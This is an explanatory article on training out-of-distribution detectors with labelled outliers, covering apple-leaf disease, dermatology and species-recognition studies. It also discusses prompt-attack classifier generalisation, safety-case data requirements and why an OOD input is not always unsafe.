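*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a preprint from May 2026, uses 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, either healthy or with one of four diseases. The training outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a public collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Labelling them took no work because the study treats every image in ImageNet-O as OOD. The test outliers come from three other collections. All methods use the same small network, pretrained on ImageNet, and the table gives their FPR95.

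| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | None | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | None | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with leaves and unlabelled | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600, labelled | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy training | 1,600, labelled | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
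| Extra class for outliers | 1,600, labelled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The extra class worked almost perfectly on collections absent from its training data. Outlier exposure used the same 1,600 training images but had a higher FPR95 on flowers than the yes/no outputs, which used no outliers.

The extra class and energy training used the same outlier images, all marked as OOD. The paper nevertheless treats the extra class as an upper bound, on the grounds that it needs labelled outliers and energy training does not. In the ideal case the two methods rank inputs identically, so the gap between them probably comes from how the networks were trained. The network with the extra class started from ImageNet weights and learned classification and OOD detection together, whereas energy training and outlier exposure fine-tuned an already trained classifier at a much lower learning rate. The results therefore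 don't show that an extra class is the better method in general.

The figures for the plain classifier are also uncertain. Its AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in the paper's table and 58% in the text. The two add up to almost 100%, so one may come from a reversed ranking.

WOODS was hard to train on a dataset of this size. In early runs the penalty on rejected leaves kept growing until it dominated the loss, and the classifier's validation accuracy fell by 20%. Training became stable only when the penalty was capped and adjusted much more slowly, and the limit on rejected leaves was raised from 5% to 10%. About half of the unlabelled mixture was outliers, probably a larger share than in an orchard's own photographs.

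The test outliers came from different collections than the training outliers, but both were photographs of almost anything except apple leaves. Apple leaves all look fairly similar, so a network trained on 1,600 varied images of other things may be able to reject nearly everything else. Leaves from other crops would be a harder test. The paper lists them among the inputs that a system in an orchard would meet, but does not test them. The study also excluded leaves with several diseases and the less common disease classes, although these would have been suitable near outliers. It tested the detectors only on existing photographs, not in an orchard.

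### Rare skin conditions

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a harder test, built from 14,427 cases at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case has up to six photographs and a diagnosis that combines the opinions of several dermatologists. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases are ID, and the other 199 are OOD. No OOD condition appears in more than one data split.

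| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions (ID) | 26 (8,854 cases) | 26 (1,251 cases) | 26 (1,192 cases) |
| Rare conditions (OOD) | 68 (1,111 cases) | 66 (1,082 cases) | 65 (937 cases) |

The outlier labels come from the diagnoses, so they also give the name of each rare condition. Roy and colleagues use this by giving the network 94 outputs, one for each common condition and one for each rare condition in training. The ID score is the sum of the 26 common probabilities. The loss is

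−log *p*(correct condition) + λ × [−log *p*(correct group)]

where the group is either "common" or "rare", and λ is 0.1. Suppose the network gives a rare case a probability of 0.2 for the correct condition, 0.3 for the other rare conditions and 0.5 for the common ones. The loss is 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.69 = 1.68. If the network moves 0.3 from the common conditions to the wrong rare ones, the first term stays the same, but the second falls from 0.069 to 0.022. The network therefore gets some credit for recognising that a case is rare even when it can't name the condition, which is all it can hope to do for the 65 conditions in the test.

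| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, no outliers | 68.1% | 90.4% |
| Highest class probability, no outliers | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| One class for all outliers | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| 68 outlier classes | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| 68 outlier classes and the group term | 79.4% | 65.9% |

Labelled outliers raised AUROC by about seven points with the best method and by less than one with outlier exposure. The weight of the group term, λ, mattered just as much. With λ = 1 instead of 0.1, AUROC was 71.3%, slightly below that of the classifier that used no outliers, and accuracy on the common conditions fell from 74.0% to 50.5%.

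An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 61.4%. This is far worse than the near-perfect result on apple leaves, probably because an unfamiliar rash looks much more like a familiar rash than a car looks like a leaf.

Roy and colleagues also varied how many rare conditions the network learned from. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 conditions, 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. They see no plateau and expect further conditions to help. However, the last 17 conditions added only 0.7 points, less than the spread between repeated runs, so the gains may already have been levelling off. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the improvement could come from more variety, more data or both.

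The rare conditions in the test were all new to the detector, but the photographs came from the same pool of clinics as the training data. The detector therefore could not separate common from rare conditions by recognising a different dataset, but the results don't show how well it would work with another clinic's patients and cameras. Roy and colleagues point out that their test may be too strict, since a detector in use would sometimes be shown rare conditions it had trained on. They tested the detector on past cases and did not deploy it.

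### Species from the same collections

In the third study, the training and test outliers match closely. *COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, adds a supervised wrapper to existing classifiers that identify the species in a photograph. It computes 19 measures for each image, such as the highest class probability and the distance to the nearest training images. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then learns to combine these measures into one score.

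Hogeweg and colleagues' classifier for Norwegian vertebrates covers 972 species and other biological groups. The outliers were vertebrates from outside Norway (near), Norwegian organisms that are not vertebrates (intermediate) and ImageNet pictures without an organism label (far). They trained on 80% of each collection and tested on the rest. The table shows the share of outliers detected when the threshold rejects 1% of the ID images that the classifier classifies correctly.

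| Test outliers | Highest class probability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates from outside Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Norwegian non-vertebrates | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet, no organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |

The combined score detected many more outliers of every kind. It still missed a third of the foreign vertebrates, though the test included only 230 images of them. Part of the gain comes from using many measures and part from training on labelled outliers of the same kinds. The comparison can't separate these two effects because the highest class probability uses neither. Training a forest on ImageNet pictures alone and testing it on foreign vertebrates would have shown how much of the gain carries over to unseen outliers.

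The 1% false-alarm rate also leaves out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Hogeweg and colleagues trained the forest to reject these along with the outliers, because labelling them as ID might have interfered with its training. On the vertebrate test images, the detector rejected 15.1% of the confident, serious mistakes and 36.3% of the other mistakes. With misclassified images included, it rejected about 4.3% of all ID images. An app could reasonably ask the user for a better photograph when this happens, but a biologist looking for new species would have to sort through the rejected images.

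Some of the outlier labels were doubtful too. The detector for broad groups of organisms missed one "outlier", an ImageNet picture labelled as furniture, and Hogeweg and colleagues attribute the error to the label. They tested the detector on collected images and report no trial of it in an app.

### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

The performance of classifiers that screen prompts for a language model also depends on the source of the examples. Developers train them on harmless prompts and known attacks, which roughly correspond to ID data and training outliers. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets of such prompts and tested a classifier on each one after training it on the others. The classifiers did clearly worse than on an ordinary test split, where the training and test prompts come from the same sources.

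Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can get the right answer by recognising the dataset. Fomin, who works for a security company, also found that performance dropped on mixed datasets, and standard remedies such as reweighting the examples did not remove the drop. In the academic paper *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) similarly found that classifiers trained on just one of three datasets generally scored lower on prompts from the other two.

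### What a safety case asks of the data

Safety engineers need more than an average score on collected data. They write a safety case, a structured argument with documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an autonomous system, the argument applies only within the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues set four requirements for the data used for a machine-learning component and judge each relative to this domain. The table applies them to a skin-condition classifier. The first example comes from Roy and colleagues' test data, and the others are hypothetical.

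| Requirement | What the developers have to show | How the data could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The data for training, testing and verification cover the intended domain | Only 46 of the 1,543 cases with a recorded skin type show dark brown or black skin |
| Relevant | The training data contain no OOD examples | A doctor has mistaken a rare condition for eczema |
| Accurate | Collecting and processing the data has not shifted their distribution by accident | One clinic's software compresses its photographs more heavily |
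| Balanced | The mix of data within and between classes suits the purpose | A dangerous condition has very few cases |

Supervised detectors need OOD examples to learn from, so the relevance requirement would rule them out if taken literally. For these detectors, the requirement has to mean that no outliers are hidden among the examples labelled ID. Relevance then depends mostly on the labels and completeness mostly on coverage, so a safety case needs separate evidence for each.

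A balanced dataset doesn't need equal numbers of each class or the proportions found in use. Powdery mildew makes up 8% of the apple-leaf photographs, and the plant-disease study compensated by showing the network the rarer diseases more often. For a safety case, the developers would have to explain why their chosen mix suits the harm each kind of mistake can do.

### Why completeness depends on a boundary

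Hodge and colleagues explain the limits of completeness with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could possibly encounter. C, the operational design domain, is inside W, and M, the part of that domain that the model represents, is inside C. M contains gaps, marked B, where the model has learned something badly.

| Region | Example for a European car | What the developers can do |
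|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | Detect it and fall back to a safe action |
| In C but outside M | A rare European sign with too few training images | Collect more images or narrow the domain |
| B, inside M | A sign in the training data that the model failed to learn | Change the model or its training |

Developers can argue for the completeness of C because they decide what belongs to it. Suppose the domain consists of 43 kinds of sign, three kinds of weather, day and night, and four cameras, which makes 43 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 1,032 combinations. The carmaker can count its images of each combination and find those with too few. If it has no images of stop signs in snow at night, it can take some, or state that the car must not drive itself in snow. An independent reviewer can check the count and whether the list of conditions is sensible.

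The argument is still not a proof, because developers may fail to list a condition, such as signs with stickers on them, which would then be missing from both the plan and the data. Hodge and colleagues call the difference between what developers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify a "semantic gap". They also say that developers cannot fully specify or exhaustively test the data of an open environment. But within a bounded domain, developers can add a newly discovered condition to the list and collect data for it.

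The region outside C has no such list. The carmaker can add Chinese signs, hedges and advertising boards to its training outliers, but it has no total to compare them with. It can at most estimate how common the remaining kinds are. If a random sample of 3,000 images from its cars contains no unfamiliar kind of outlier, the carmaker can be 95% confident that such outliers make up less than 0.1% of what those cars see. A million images could still contain almost a thousand, and the sample doesn't show what they look like. The estimate also fails once the cars drive somewhere new.

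Roy and colleagues' data are also incomplete. Their 199 rare conditions come from about 14,000 cases at 17 sites, and many more skin conditions exist. A clinic can check whether its data cover the 26 common conditions across ages, skin types and cameras, but it can't check whether 68 rare conditions represent all the others.

The boundary disappears for a car that is supposed to drive itself anywhere. In Hodge and colleagues' diagram, C then equals W, so the training data would have to cover the whole world to be complete. In a narrower domain, such as a factory line that only ever carries 20 known products, the developers might be able to list nearly everything that could turn up by mistake. They could then argue that the training outliers are complete as well, although the safety case would depend on the assumption that nothing else can get onto the line.

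### When OOD does not mean unsafe

Even with complete data and correct labels, ID/OOD decisions would not be the same as safety decisions, and Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat them as equivalent. A robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under a black one, so stopping it there would be pointless. Conversely, an input from region B lies inside the domain but can still lead to a dangerous mistake. High detection accuracy doesn't guarantee safety either. If a car's detector checks ten images a second and is right 99% of the time, it makes 360 mistakes an hour, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does after each one.

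Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis, whether the patient's condition was common or rare, and 0.5 to declining to diagnose a common condition. Their ensemble had its lowest total penalty at a threshold where it detected 92% of the rare cases.

That threshold may not suit a clinic, because 44% of the test cases were rare, compared with about 20% in the original data. When rare conditions are less common, a larger share of the cases the detector rejects are ordinary ones, so the threshold with the lowest total penalty would reject fewer cases. The penalty is also the same for all wrong diagnoses, even though dermatologists had sorted the rare conditions by risk, from temporary discomfort to permanent impairment or death. The ensemble did best on the high-risk group, with an AUROC of 89.2%, but this group had only 64 cases.

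Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to set measurable requirements before building the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, and to keep monitoring the system in use. New kinds of input found through monitoring can become labelled training outliers. Each addition may change the domain as well as the detector, so developers have to revisit the specification and update the safety case before relying on the new version.
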